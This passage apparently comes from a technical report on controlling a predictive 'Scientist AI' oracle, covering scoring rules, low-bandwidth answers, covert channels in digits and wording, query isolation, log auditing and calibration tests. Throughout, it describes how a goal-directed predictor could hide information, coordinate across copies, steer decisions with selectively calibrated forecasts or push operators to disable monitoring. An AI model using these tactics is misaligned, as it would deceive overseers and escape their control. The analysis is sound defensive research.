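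The narrower rule leaves the oracle no choice as long as its estimates are honest. If a predictor falsely put the starting chance at 65%, just above the unstable point, the same rule would produce a range of 65% to 90%. Heitzig also lists how to estimate reactions to unreleased reports as an open question, because only the report that the oracle actually makes can be compared with an outcome.

### Why scoring accuracy is not enough

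A predictor whose only goal is a good score can still have a reason to influence outcomes. Developers often train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster that reports its real beliefs. This guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues studied cases where it does.

Suppose, for example, that an event has a 30% chance if the forecaster reports 30%, and that any other report moves the chance a fifth of the way from 30% towards the reported figure. Only a report of 30% matches the resulting chance. It earns an expected 0.580 points under the quadratic score, a common scoring rule. A report of 23.3% lowers the chance to 28.7% and earns an expected 0.585 points. This report is less accurate, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, which raises the expected score by more than the error lowers it.

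Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, in which the best-scoring report is not the self-consistent one. If the reaction to reports varies smoothly and at random, a report between the extremes of 0 and 1 is almost never both self-consistent and best-scoring. In the 948 random cases they simulated, each with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

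Better scoring rules solve only part of the problem. For questions with two possible outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly reports affect the outcome. Such a rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it may be much less accurate near 1/2 than near 2/3. It also still favours the highest or lowest self-consistent report, which is 90% or 10% in the bank example. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

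The researchers found it more promising to change what the training optimizes. The forecaster can treat the current chances as fixed while it improves its report, then observe the new chances and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a self-consistent report without rewarding influence on the outcome. In the bank example, the starting point would determine whether the process ends at 10% or 90%. The ban in Scientist AI on training signals that depend on an answer's effects serves the same purpose. These methods remove one source of goals, but they do not restrain a predictor that has acquired a goal in some other way.

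### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the answers. People write a list of permitted answers, leaving out any that might lead to the oracle's release. The oracle picks one, and people read it and act on it. Once the outcome is known, the oracle receives its reward and the episode ends. For instance, it might pick which of five companies' shares will perform best over the next week, earning 1 point for the best, 0 for the worst and something in between for the others.

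The reward for each answer has to depend only on that answer. An oracle that also optimized for later rewards might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Like the safety of the counterfactual oracle, this condition depends on the system's goals. But a few lines of code can reject any answer that isn't on the list, whatever those goals are, so a predictor with a hidden goal would still have to choose one of the five companies.

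The main drawback is that the predictor's answers are limited to options its operators thought of. It can choose between three explanations for a failed experiment but cannot suggest a fourth, and it cannot give reasons. That excludes much of what people want from a scientific assistant. Some choices are also hard to score. If an oracle picks one research project from a list, the project's success alone does not show whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and comparing the two.

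People read every answer from a low-bandwidth oracle, so its predictions can be self-fulfilling. The problem is worst when naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. If investors rush to buy whichever share the oracle names, its answer effectively determines which share rises. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. Such questions are easy to write about last year's rainfall but much harder to write about next week's share prices.

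### Whether yes-or-no answers are safe

The shortest useful list of permitted answers is yes and no. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either answer would get an oracle released. But this format does not prevent the harm that can follow when people act on a false answer. If a hospital asks whether a batch of medicine is contaminated, a false "no" could kill patients. If operators ask whether they can safely switch off a monitoring tool, a false "yes" could lead them to remove one of their main controls.

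Short answers that seem safe separately can also be unsafe together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that operators consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, which allows 32 different answers. To ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, they get half of the answer from each of two oracles. Each half is considered safe, but some of the 1,024 combinations may not be. The same could happen if engineers chose a design by asking 20 yes-or-no questions, since the answers would select one of about a million possible designs.

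Bengio and colleagues consider it safe to split a question only if people can verify the answer to each part before asking the next. For an engineering design, that could mean testing one component before asking about another. They also suggest dividing the total risk allowed for a deployment among its releases. If the risks added up, a total of 0.5 in log-odds spread evenly over 100 releases would allow 0.005 for each. This method relies on the predictor's own risk estimates, but a cap on the number of answers about any one project would not.

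A short answer can still be unsafe, but it has an important advantage over a page of text because people can work out in advance what they would do after each permitted answer. If a laboratory asks which of two approved experiments to run first, the worst a goal-directed predictor can do is put them in the less useful order. In the contaminated medicine example, the hospital can decide beforehand that a "yes" will stop the batch and a "no" will only send it on to the usual laboratory test. A false "yes" would then waste a batch, which could be serious if the medicine is scarce, but a false "no" could release a contaminated batch only if the test also failed.

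## Limiting hidden information in numbers and explanations

A fixed format limits what a predictor can state openly, but its answers may still carry information that readers do not notice. Suppose a predictor puts the chance that a machine will fail at 0.372816, and an engineer plans the maintenance around 37%, ignoring the last four digits. A goal-directed predictor could use those digits as a hidden channel, because it could set them to anything without making the forecast noticeably worse.

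Computer security has a well-developed theory of the covert channels that Lampson described. The theory is useful here because it gives an upper limit on how much information could pass, even if nobody knows whether or how the program is hiding anything.

### Who could receive the information

A hidden channel has little effect without a receiver. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) describes a covert channel as the capacity of a pair of users to communicate, and *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) notes that the two must also synchronise. The last four digits of the machine forecast therefore have no effect if nobody can interpret them. The 37% could still mislead the engineer, but through its visible value rather than a hidden message.

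The most likely receiver of hidden information is the predictor itself. It keeps no memory between queries, but if the scaffold copies earlier answers into later questions, those answers can act as memory. The same trained network would write and read the hidden information, so it would not need a code shared with another system.

The receiver could also be another AI model, such as a judge that assesses answers before release. The risk is greater if the two models share much of their training. The receiver might also be someone outside the organisation who tampered with the training data and now reads the published forecasts. It might be a future predictor, since Bengio and colleagues allow later training data to include the observed effects of a deployment. Contextualization would mark an old forecast as a predictor's past output, but the record could still contain every digit of the forecast,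 including any that carry hidden information.

Operators can remove some of these receivers. The scaffold can include only rounded figures in later queries and pass the unrounded ones only to ordinary code, which does arithmetic with them and cannot follow hidden instructions. But nobody can list all the future readers of a published forecast, so operators also need to limit how much hidden information each answer can contain.

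### Counting the possible answers

Millen (1987) criticised some formal models of information flow because they showed only whether information could flow, regardless of how little. Information theory measures the amount. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the standard definition of a channel's capacity per use as the largest possible value of

H(X) − H(X | Y),

where X is what the sender transmits and Y is what arrives. H(X) is the entropy of X, meaning the average number of bits needed to identify it. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the receiver has seen Y. Without noise, nothing remains uncertain, and the entropy is greatest when all the possible answers are equally likely. An answer with N possible values can therefore carry at most log₂ N bits, and k such answers can carry at most k times as much.

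| Format of the answer | Possible answers | Maximum bits per answer | Maximum bits in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Nearest 5% | 21 | 4.4 | 4,392 |
| Nearest 1% | 101 | 6.7 | 6,658 |
| Six decimal places | 1,000,001 | 19.9 | 19,932 |

At 8 bits per character, 1,000 answers with six decimal places could hold about 2,500 characters of text, while answers rounded to the nearest 5% could hold about 550. If several predictors serve the same reader, operators should add up their capacities. Gligor warns that analysing channels one at a time can miss what they carry together.

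Bengio and colleagues give every answer a fixed number of binary digits, B, but do not specify B. Their deployed predictor either returns one of 2^B − 1 probabilities or abstains, so each query yields at most B bits of information. Operators can lower this limit by choosing a small B or having the scaffold round the answers, and the limit holds whatever the predictor's goals are.

The bound also holds whether or not the receiver cooperates. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) treats capacity as a suitable measure when two parties are trying to communicate, but not when an eavesdropper picks up an accidental leak. For leaks it uses a different, generally larger measure, which cannot exceed log₂ N either.

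These figures include the honest content of the answers. The greater worry is how much a predictor can vary its answers without becoming noticeably less accurate. About 10,000 six-digit probabilities round to 37%, so choosing among them could convey 13 bits with almost no loss of accuracy. If answers must be multiples of 5%, the predictor usually has to shift its answer by 5 percentage points to convey anything extra. That makes the forecast worse, and comparing forecasts with enough outcomes could reveal it.

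Operators can tighten the limit by checking how often each answer occurs. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives upper limits on hidden information from the entropy of the outputs that a monitor permits. Suppose half of all honest answers on the 5% grid are 0% and the other 20 values are equally common. If the predictor must match those frequencies, each answer can carry at most 3.2 bits on average, down from 4.4.

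### Why a low capacity may not be enough

Capacity is a long-run average, so a channel with low capacity can still leak a dangerous short message. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time to send and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its capacity is zero, yet it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 units of time. They propose a "small message criterion", which specifies the length, speed and accuracy of the messages that operators will tolerate.

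Operators might limit what any outside reader can receive from a predictor to 100 bits a month. That would allow 22 answers on the 5% grid but only five with six decimal places. In some cases even one bit is too many, because it could tell a waiting accomplice to act. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that many applications should not tolerate even low-bandwidth covert channels. Even a format with only two possible answers fails that standard, so where a single bit could do serious harm, the only remedy is to keep the answers from anyone who might be waiting for a signal.

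Adding random noise to the answers also reduces capacity, but it damages honest answers. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a database in which 15 users must all approve an update, and the result could carry hidden information. If each user refuses at random 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an honest update then needs nearly five attempts on average. Rounding is usually better for a predictor because it removes the least useful digits first.

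### What rounding costs

The best evidence on how much accuracy is lost by rounding comes from human forecasters. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions. They sorted the forecasts into ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range and measured how much the Brier score, an average of squared errors, got worse.

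Rounding forecasts to seven equal ranges raised the error by an average of 1.9% across all forecasters. It raised the error of "superforecasters", the top 2% of each year, by 40%, partly because their original errors were small. With three ranges, the increases were 12% for all forecasters and 236% for superforecasters. More skilled forecasters lose more from rounding, so a very capable predictor might lose more than any of these people did.

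A 5% grid allows 21 possible answers, which is much finer than seven ranges. Detail beyond about 11 levels produced no measurable gain for the average superforecaster, and about three quarters of all the forecasts were multiples of 5%. For questions like these, rounding to the grid would probably reduce accuracy very little.

Rounding loses the most accuracy at the extremes. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into seven ranges, the superforecasters' error rose by 1.8% for forecasts near 50% but by 86% for those below about 14%. Among the other forecasters, rounding extreme forecasts slightly improved the typical result, apparently by correcting overconfidence. Rounding extreme forecasts therefore hurts accurate predictors most, and those are the ones worth consulting about rare disasters.

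Rounding too early also spreads errors through later calculations. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of an analyst who rounds the risk of famine from 12% to 10%, which introduces an error of one sixth into any estimate that builds on it. The scaffold should therefore calculate with unrounded figures and round only the answer it releases. Otherwise, the guardrail would stop working because rounding could hide the harm it is meant to detect. In the earlier logging example, releasing an answer raised the risk of harm from 1% to 1.2%, but both figures round to 0% on a 5% grid, so the guardrail would register no added risk.

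### A better grid for small risks

If a million people receive a vaccine, a 0.1% risk of serious injury means about 1,000 injuries, and a 0.01% risk means about 100. Rounding to a 5% grid turns both risks into 0%. Rounding 0.1% to zero adds only a millionth to the expected Brier score. A logarithmic score penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so an injury after a forecast of 0% would bring an infinite penalty.

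niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, argues for measuring precision in log-odds, the scale that the guardrail already uses. On a scale of equal percentages, 96% and 99.99999% are about as far apart as 51% and 55%, even though the chance of failure is 1 in 25 at 96% and 1 in 10 million at 99.99999%.

A grid of whole-number log-odds from −10 to 10 also has 21 values, so it holds the same 4.4 bits as the 5% grid. The vaccine risks of 0.1% and 0.01% become about 0.09% and 0.012%, which keeps them clearly apart. Within the range of the grid, rounding changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.65. But the values near the middle (27%, 50% and 73%) are far apart, so a forecast of 60% becomes 50%. Halving the steps gives 41 values and adds about one bit per answer.

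Some evidence suggests that steps of this size are fine enough for human forecasts. niplav added random noise to forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, and found that the noise had to span about 1.2 units of log-odds before the average logarithmic score worsened by 0.01. Rounding log-odds to whole numbers creates errors that span a narrower range, 1 unit. niplav describes the method as shaky, and the 0.01 cut-off is arbitrary, so operators should repeat the test on their own predictor's past answers.

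Operators should choose the grid for each type of question in advance. An election forecast might use steps of 5%, and a question about a rare accident might use log-odds. If the predictor could choose the grid, that choice could also carry hidden information.

### Explanations leave far more room

The wording of an explanation leaves much more room for hidden information than a number does. If a 300-word explanation has 100 places where either of two phrasings would do, it has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions. The choice among them could carry 100 bits, about as much as 23 probabilities on the 5% grid. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that language models can hide some information in ordinary-looking text, though how much and how reliably depended on the model and the setting.

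Bengio and colleagues expect the penalty on longer theories to discourage hidden meanings as well as hidden agendas. This is a reason to expect a predictor to use words in their ordinary sense, but the penalty does not limit the choice between two plain phrasings with the same meaning, so any limit on that choice has to come from the scaffold.

The strictest option is a fixed template. For example, an explanation might name three factors from a list of 200 and state for each one whether it raised or lowered the probability and whether the effect was small, medium or large. The scaffold can print the factors in alphabetical order so their order conveys nothing. The template still allows about 284 million explanations, so each one can carry about 28 bits, which is more than a probability with six decimal places can carry. The user loses any reason that is not on the list and any account of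 how the factors interact.

Formal statements, such as equations or logical formulas, allow explanations that nobody wrote in advance. Ordinary code can rename the variables, sort the parts and delete duplicates, which removes the freedom to choose names and order. Some freedom remains because the same content can take many forms. Bengio and colleagues note that different programs can express the same causal model and that recognising when they do can be difficult. Formal language also drops meaning it cannot express. A nurse's note that a patient "doesn't look right" might become a yes-or-no statement about fever, which is easier to check but omits what worried the nurse.

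A third approach is to have a second model restate the explanation's claims in its own words and to show the user only that version. This removes most of the original phrasing, punctuation and layout, but keeps the predictor's choice of facts. If 40 facts are relevant and the explanation mentions 10, there are about 848 million possible selections, so the choice could carry up to about 30 bits of hidden information. A faithful restatement would preserve that information, along with any misleading argument.

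Restatement by a second model gives a weaker guarantee than a template, because the new version is still free text and nobody can calculate in advance how much of the hidden information survives. The second model could also receive that information, so it should be trained separately, have no memory, and output only the restated text. Even an honest model may change "possibly" to "probably" or leave out an important condition.

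Comparing probabilities is one way to detect such losses. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether a predictor's answers stay the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated. The scaffold could ask for each claim's probability before and after restatement and flag any large difference. A goal-directed predictor could return matching probabilities for claims that differ in meaning, so a person should also compare a sample of the original and restated texts.

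### Why a theory cannot be shortened in the same way

Rounding and restatement work because users don't need the last digits of a probability or the exact wording of a reason. But they do need the content of a new theory or design, since that is what they asked for. A protein made of 100 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, is one of 20¹⁰⁰ sequences and takes about 432 bits to specify. Rewording its description leaves the sequence unchanged, and replacing even one amino acid may stop the protein from working.

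Some of those 432 bits are necessary for the protein's function, and others may reflect a free choice by the predictor. Biologists who do not fully understand the protein cannot tell which are which, so they cannot remove only the freely chosen bits. They could instead have the predictor choose among 32 proteins that people had already designed, which would reduce its answer to 5 bits, but it would then be a low-bandwidth oracle and would no longer produce a new design.

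When several theories fit the evidence equally well, operators can limit the system's freedom to choose among them. Choosing one of 64 such theories can convey up to 6 bits unrelated to the evidence. The scaffold could instead show all 64 in a fixed order, or apply a public rule such as choosing the shortest. However, the predictor or the component that proposes explanations would still supply the list, and it might omit theories that fit the evidence just as well.

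## Isolating queries and auditing the query log

Rounding and templates limit how much information one answer can contain, but a deployed predictor may give thousands of answers, and a goal-directed one could spread an attempt to cause harm across them. Operators can make this harder by isolating queries from each other. They can also keep a query log and search it for patterns that wouldn't be visible in any single answer.

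### What statelessness requires

An agent usually carries an internal state from one step to the next that stores its goals and what it knows about its situation. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues excluded such a state from their design for Scientist AI. Each query goes to a fresh instance of the predictor, and two identical queries give identical results. The network may keep intermediate results while it reads a long text piece by piece, but the software resets them before the next query.

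Ordinary language models are already close to stateless. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a model is a function from a prompt to an answer, and that its parameters do not change between calls. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages with each new one. A scaffold can keep a predictor stateless by sending each query without the earlier ones.

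Bengio and colleagues also want questions not to mention the AI itself, because a hidden agent could use such clues to work out its situation. If a question has to mention the AI, it should state that the AI is disconnected from the world.

The guardrail cannot follow this advice because its questions are about how likely the harm event H is if the scaffold releases the predictor's answer. A question that assumed the answer had no influence would be useless. A goal-directed predictor could recognise the guardrail's questions by their form and give false estimates only for them, which is another reason to put them to a separately trained judge.

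### Copies can follow one policy without communicating

Isolation stops copies of the predictor from exchanging messages, but all the copies share the same weights, the numbers set during training. Suppose training produced a network that understates the failure risk of any part made by a certain supplier. If a thousand engineers asked about a thousand parts, every copy would favour that supplier, even with no communication between copies.

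The predictor in the earlier example, which steers a number to 20, works the same way. Its forecasts depend only on the number's current position, which is part of the question, so a different copy of the predictor could make each forecast. No copy needs a memory of earlier forecasts, because the number's position already reflects their effect.

Even different models can coordinate to some extent. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 language models on games that reward players for choosing the same option without communicating. The models often matched or outperformed people, though they did worse when the obvious choice depended on cultural knowledge. Models from the same family agreed more often, and longer reasoning did not help. Copies of one predictor have an easier task, since they all compute the same function.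 In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues more generally that shared conventions let systems coordinate using very little information, so restricting that information does not necessarily reduce the harm.

Statelessness rules out plans that depend on what other copies of the predictor have done. A predictor could not limit itself to one false answer a month, because it would have no record of whether it had already given one. It could instead follow a rule based on the question, such as giving false answers about a particular dam, but it would then repeat the false answer whenever someone asked a matching question. This would leave more evidence in the log than a single false answer.

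### How context can restore memory

Users can accidentally undo statelessness by pasting an earlier answer into a new question or attaching a report that cites last month's forecasts. Doing this repeatedly creates the kind of loop that can turn Scientist AI into an agent.

Queries are hard to isolate in scientific work. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose, the predictor suggests theories and experiments, people run the experiments, and the results inform the next round. The scaffold can pass on the measurements without the predictor's earlier explanations, which removes any information hidden in the wording. But if the predictor helped choose the experiments, it has already influenced which measurements were taken.

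The guardrail needs some query history, since the tenth part of a design may look harmless to anyone who has not seen the other nine. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues allowed its context to include past queries. If the predictor itself estimates the risk, however, giving it the history also gives it a memory. It is safer to give the history only to ordinary code and a separately trained judge.

### What the log should record

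A good log lets someone who was not there reconstruct each answer and trace what people did with it.

| Entry | What it allows an auditor to do |
|---|---|
| Query and full context, including anything the scaffold added | See what information the predictor had, including any earlier answers |
| Model version and random seed | Run the same calculation again |
| Unrounded answer and original explanation | Compare them with what the user saw |
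| Release decision, both risk estimates and the threshold | Check that the scaffold followed its own rule |
| User and project | Find related questions from different people |
| Later use | Connect the answer to decisions and outcomes |

The query log needs to include the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, because the predictor may average over explanations that another component samples at random. Without the seed, two runs of the same query could differ, and a deliberately false answer could be mistaken for the result of unlucky sampling.

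The hardest log entry to complete is the record of how an answer was later used. Operators can give every released answer a reference number and require staff to cite it in any design, purchase or safety decision that relies on the answer. If a pump later fails, investigators can find the forecasts behind the decision to install it. They will still miss any use that people do not report, such as someone repeating a forecast from memory in conversation.

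### Finding patterns in the log

Answers that lean the same way are one warning sign. Suppose an auditor compares 40 forecasts about one supplier's parts with those of a separately trained model. If each difference were equally likely to favour or disfavour the supplier, at least 30 of the 40 would favour it only about 0.1% of the time. An auditor who grouped the log in 1,000 different ways would expect about one such result by chance, so it is better to choose the groups in advance, starting with questions relevant to the named harm events.

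A bias toward the supplier does not prove that the predictor has a goal, since its training data might have included too many of the supplier's brochures. The operators should stop relying on these forecasts in either case, because the bias can lead to the same faulty purchase.

Auditors can also replay queries with the same context, model version and seed. A different answer may mean that someone altered the record or replaced the model, or that the predictor has a memory nobody knew about. Harmless rounding differences can also change the answer if the computer performs the steps of a long calculation in another order, so operators need to fix the order or allow for tiny differences.

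Getting the same answer when a query is replayed is only weak reassurance, since a stateless predictor would also repeat a false answer. Replaying the query with part of the context removed, such as the user's name or an earlier answer, is more informative. If deleting an unrelated earlier answer changes the predicted risk of a valve failure from 2% to 9%, that answer was affecting the forecast when it should not have been.

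The third pattern is a chain in which one answer becomes part of the next question. The scaffold can search each new context for the text or reference numbers of released answers. Exact searches miss paraphrases, so auditors also need to read some projects from start to finish. Follow-up questions are normal in research, but a chain is most worrying when people act on each answer without deciding anything themselves. Operators could require a person's approval after a fixed number of linked answers.

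### How small risks add up

The guardrail limits the added risk of a single release to α, while A_safe limits the added risk of the whole deployment. Suppose α is 0.01 in log-odds, so one release can raise a 1% risk to about 1.01%. If the effects add up, 10,000 releases could add 100, which would make the harm practically certain. A total limit of 1, which would let a 1% risk rise to about 2.7%, allows 0.0001 for each of those releases.

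Such a small allowance is difficult to apply. If the risk starts at 1%, the allowance is a rise of about one in a million. If the predictor returned probabilities with 10 binary digits, it could only report values in steps of about 0.1 percentage points, which is a thousand times too coarse. Representing a rise this small would take about 20 binary digits.

It would also need extremely accurate risk estimates. Suppose none of the 10,000 releases affects H, but the estimates of added risk contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001. With an allowance of 0.0001 per release, the scaffold would withhold about 46% of these harmless answers. A running total would not solve the problem, because the guardrail counts negative differences as zero. The errors would therefore not cancel out, and the total would reach 1 after about 2,500 harmless releases.

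LawZero's argument assumes that the total stays within A_safe for an honest predictor, but anyone who deploys one still has to establish how the risk of each release relates to that total. Bengio and colleagues suggest a running budget as well as a fixed allowance per release, and leave periodic resets and changing thresholds to future work. Resets could be dangerous if the effects of earlier releases last. A budget of 1 that reset monthly would allow an increase of 12 over a year, enough to raise a 1% risk to 99.9%.

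The individual estimates can add up to less than the true total. Suppose two engineers ask differently worded questions, and either answer would persuade the company to switch off query logging. The guardrail assesses each answer assuming that the scaffold follows its usual rule for the other one. If the other answer will be released anyway, withholding this one won't keep logging on. The estimated added risk can therefore be zero for both answers, and the scaffold releases both, even though the predictor's estimates are honest.

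Operators can avoid this by assessing the releases in order. Let L₀ be the log-odds of H if the scaffold withholds every answer, and let Lₖ be the log-odds if it releases the first k answers and withholds the rest. The total added risk of n releases is

Lₙ − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + … + (Lₙ − Lₙ₋₁).

Each bracket is the added risk of one release, given the releases before it. The first engineer's answer now accounts for all of the risk, so the scaffold would withhold it. If no bracket exceeds 0.0001, then 10,000 releases cannot add more than 1 to the risk. This holds for a fixed list of questions, but in practice people choose later questions in response to earlier answers. The calculation still relies on somebody's risk estimates.

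### What database research adds

Researchers have studied a similar problem in databases that answer questions about groups while keeping individual records secret. Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing* gives an example with four secret values, each 0 or 1. A user learns that x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. None of these totals reveals a value by itself, but together they reveal all four. The last two equations imply that x and y are equal, so the first becomes 2x + w = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and w = 1, which makes y = 0 and z = 1.

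Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, modelled a database as a string of bits and each query as a request for the sum of some of them. They proved that adding enough random noise to the answers to prevent a breach makes the database almost useless, unless the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of records. Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, saw such a cap on queries as increasingly realistic because databases were growing so large.

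Some attacks on noisy databases reveal nothing until the attacker has made many queries, and then expose a large share of the secrets at once. A long record of harmless releases is therefore weak evidence that further releases are safe.

For a predictor, a cap on releases should apply to each project as well as each user, since colleagues can pool their answers. The cap is harder to set than it is for a database, whose operators know which records are secret and can often calculate what a set of true answers reveals. Nobody can calculate how 10,000 forecasts will combine to affect H.

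### When a refusal reveals the answer

An auditor can check a set of answers after releasing them or check each query before answering it. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, showed that methods designed for the first task can fail at the second because refusals leak information. In an example from Nissim, included in Shmatikov's lecture, a user learns that three secret numbers add up to 15, then asks for the largest and is refused. The answer would reveal individual values only if all three numbers were 5, so the refusal reveals that they are.

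Their solution is an auditor that decides whether to answer a new query without looking at its true answer. It uses only the new query and the past queries and answers. The user already has all of these and could work out the decision alone, so a refusal reveals nothing new. However, this auditor has to refuse some harmless requests. For example, after giving the sum, it must always refuse to give the largest number, even if the numbers are 2, 6 and 7. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes working out what each refusal reveals and taking that into account when auditing later queries.

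Scientist AI's guardrail has the same weakness because it tests the answer itself. Suppose the scaffold releases forecasts of a bank failure up to 20% and withholds higher ones because they might start a run. Once depositors know the rule, they can infer from a refusal that the forecast is above 20%, and the run may start anyway. If the refusal raises the chance of a run from 2% to 10%, the log-odds rise by 1.7. The guardrail doesn't count this increase because abstaining is its baseline.

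A goal-directed predictor could also cause refusals deliberately by exaggerating the risk of a release. A refusal then works as a third answer, so a yes-or-no format can carry up to 1.58 bits instead of 1.

The scaffold could instead check every permitted answer to a question and abstain if any of them would be too risky. If answers range from 0% to 100% in 5% steps, that takes 21 checks. A refusal would no longer depend directly on the forecast, but it might still reflect what the predictor knows about the bank, because the predictor estimates the risks. Under a fixed rule against forecasts about individual banks, the predictor has no influence on refusals, because ordinary code applies the rule before the predictor sees the question. However, the rule also blocks harmless forecasts. If forecasts for 95 of 100 banks would have been harmless, users lose those 95 as well.

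As a compromise, the scaffold could also refuse some safe queries at random. If five of the 100 forecasts are dangerous, it could withhold those five and a random fifth of the other 95, which is 19 more. A withheld forecast would then have a 21% chance of being dangerous, instead of 100%. The scaffold has to keep the same random choice for each bank, or users could ask again. It should also word every refusal identically and record the reason only in the log, where auditors can check whether the refusals favour some banks over others.

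## Checking probabilities for calibration and coherence

Auditors can also use the query log to check the predictor's probabilities. Once an outcome is known, they can score the forecast against it. Before then, they can test for coherence, meaning whether the answers to related questions are jointly consistent with the rules of probability. These checks are good at finding ordinary errors, but a goal-directed predictor could pass them, especially on questions about rare disasters.

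### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A basic calibration test groups forecasts by their stated probability and counts how often the events in each group happened. If a predictor gives 70% to each of 100 unrelated events, about 70 should happen, though chance could easily produce any number from 61 to 79. A count of 50 would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city. Someone who forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. Someone who forecasts 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest is also perfectly calibrated if it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, but these forecasts are far more useful for planning.

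A proper scoring rule can tell the two apart. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.09. If an event has true probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with an honest report, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. For an event with a true probability of 50%, reporting 60% raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.26.

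A single forecaster's score is not enough to determine that penalty, because the first term depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. A score is informative only when compared with someone else's score on the same questions.

### How many outcomes a test needs

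Suppose an auditor suspects that a predictor reports 60% for events whose true probability is 50%. Each time such an event happens, the log-odds of the auditor's suspicion change by ln(0.5/0.6), or −0.18. Each time one doesn't happen, they change by ln(0.5/0.4), or +0.22. If the suspicion is correct, both results are equally likely, so each outcome adds about 0.02 on average. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 requires an increase of ln 20, or about 3, so the auditor needs about 150 outcomes.

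| Reported | True probability | Average evidence per outcome (nats) | Outcomes needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.02 | 150 |
| 51% | 50% | 0.0002 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.004 | 770 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.0014 | 2,100 |

These figures are averages. With 150 outcomes, the auditor has only about an even chance of reaching 20 to 1, and needs about 400 for a 90% chance.

The evidence shrinks with the square of the shift, so a shift one tenth as large takes 100 times as many outcomes to detect. Small shifts can still matter when a decision depends on a threshold. The pump starts at a predicted flood risk of 20%, so lowering a forecast from 20.5% to 19.5% would keep it off.

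A predictor could also shift very few answers by a larger amount. Suppose that of every 100 events it rates at 60%, 99 have a true probability of 60% and one has a true probability of 50%. Events in the whole group then happen 59.9% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know which questions to suspect would need about 1.4 million outcomes to detect the shift. An auditor who had picked out the right questions in advance would need outcomes for only 150 of them, and a log of 15,000 such forecasts would contain that many. This is another reason for auditors to choose their groups of questions early.

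If a catastrophe has never happened, auditors have no occurrences against which to check its forecast probability. Until it happens, a forecaster who understates the risk scores better than one who reports it accurately. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of a major accident each year and the predictor reports 0.1%. Fifty years without an accident are about 1.6 times as likely under the false figure as under the true one. Auditors can score forecasts of small leaks and near misses instead, but they then have to trust the predictor about how often a small leak leads to a major accident.

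### Calibrated forecasts that steer decisions

Calibration would not be a sufficient test even with unlimited outcomes to check predictions against. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor must report the results of an investigation truthfully but can choose what to investigate.

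A predictor could do the same by choosing how much of its knowledge to reveal. Suppose it can tell which 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty. It reports a 50% probability of guilt for those 300 and for 300 innocent defendants, and 0% for the other 400. Half of the first group and none of the second are guilty, so every report is calibrated. The judge convicts 600 people, or 60%, but would have convicted 300 if the reports had been honest.

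This differs from a self-fulfilling prediction because the reports affect only what the judge does, not who is guilty. A predictor with the goal of weakening oversight could use the same method on operators who switch off any monitoring tool that is at least 50% likely to be faulty.

Auditors can detect the missing information by comparing the predictor with another forecaster who has read the same case files. The predictor's Brier score of 0.15 looks respectable next to the 0.21 from forecasting 30% for everyone, but the predictor would have scored 0 if it had been fully honest.

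A more sensitive test uses only the 600 cases that the predictor rated at 50%. Suppose a second forecaster gives 80% to half of them and 20% to the rest, and these probabilities turn out to be calibrated. Each outcome then provides about 0.19 nats of evidence that the files contained information missing from the predictor's reports. About 16 outcomes are enough for odds of 20 to 1, whereas detecting a small shift in probability takes thousands.

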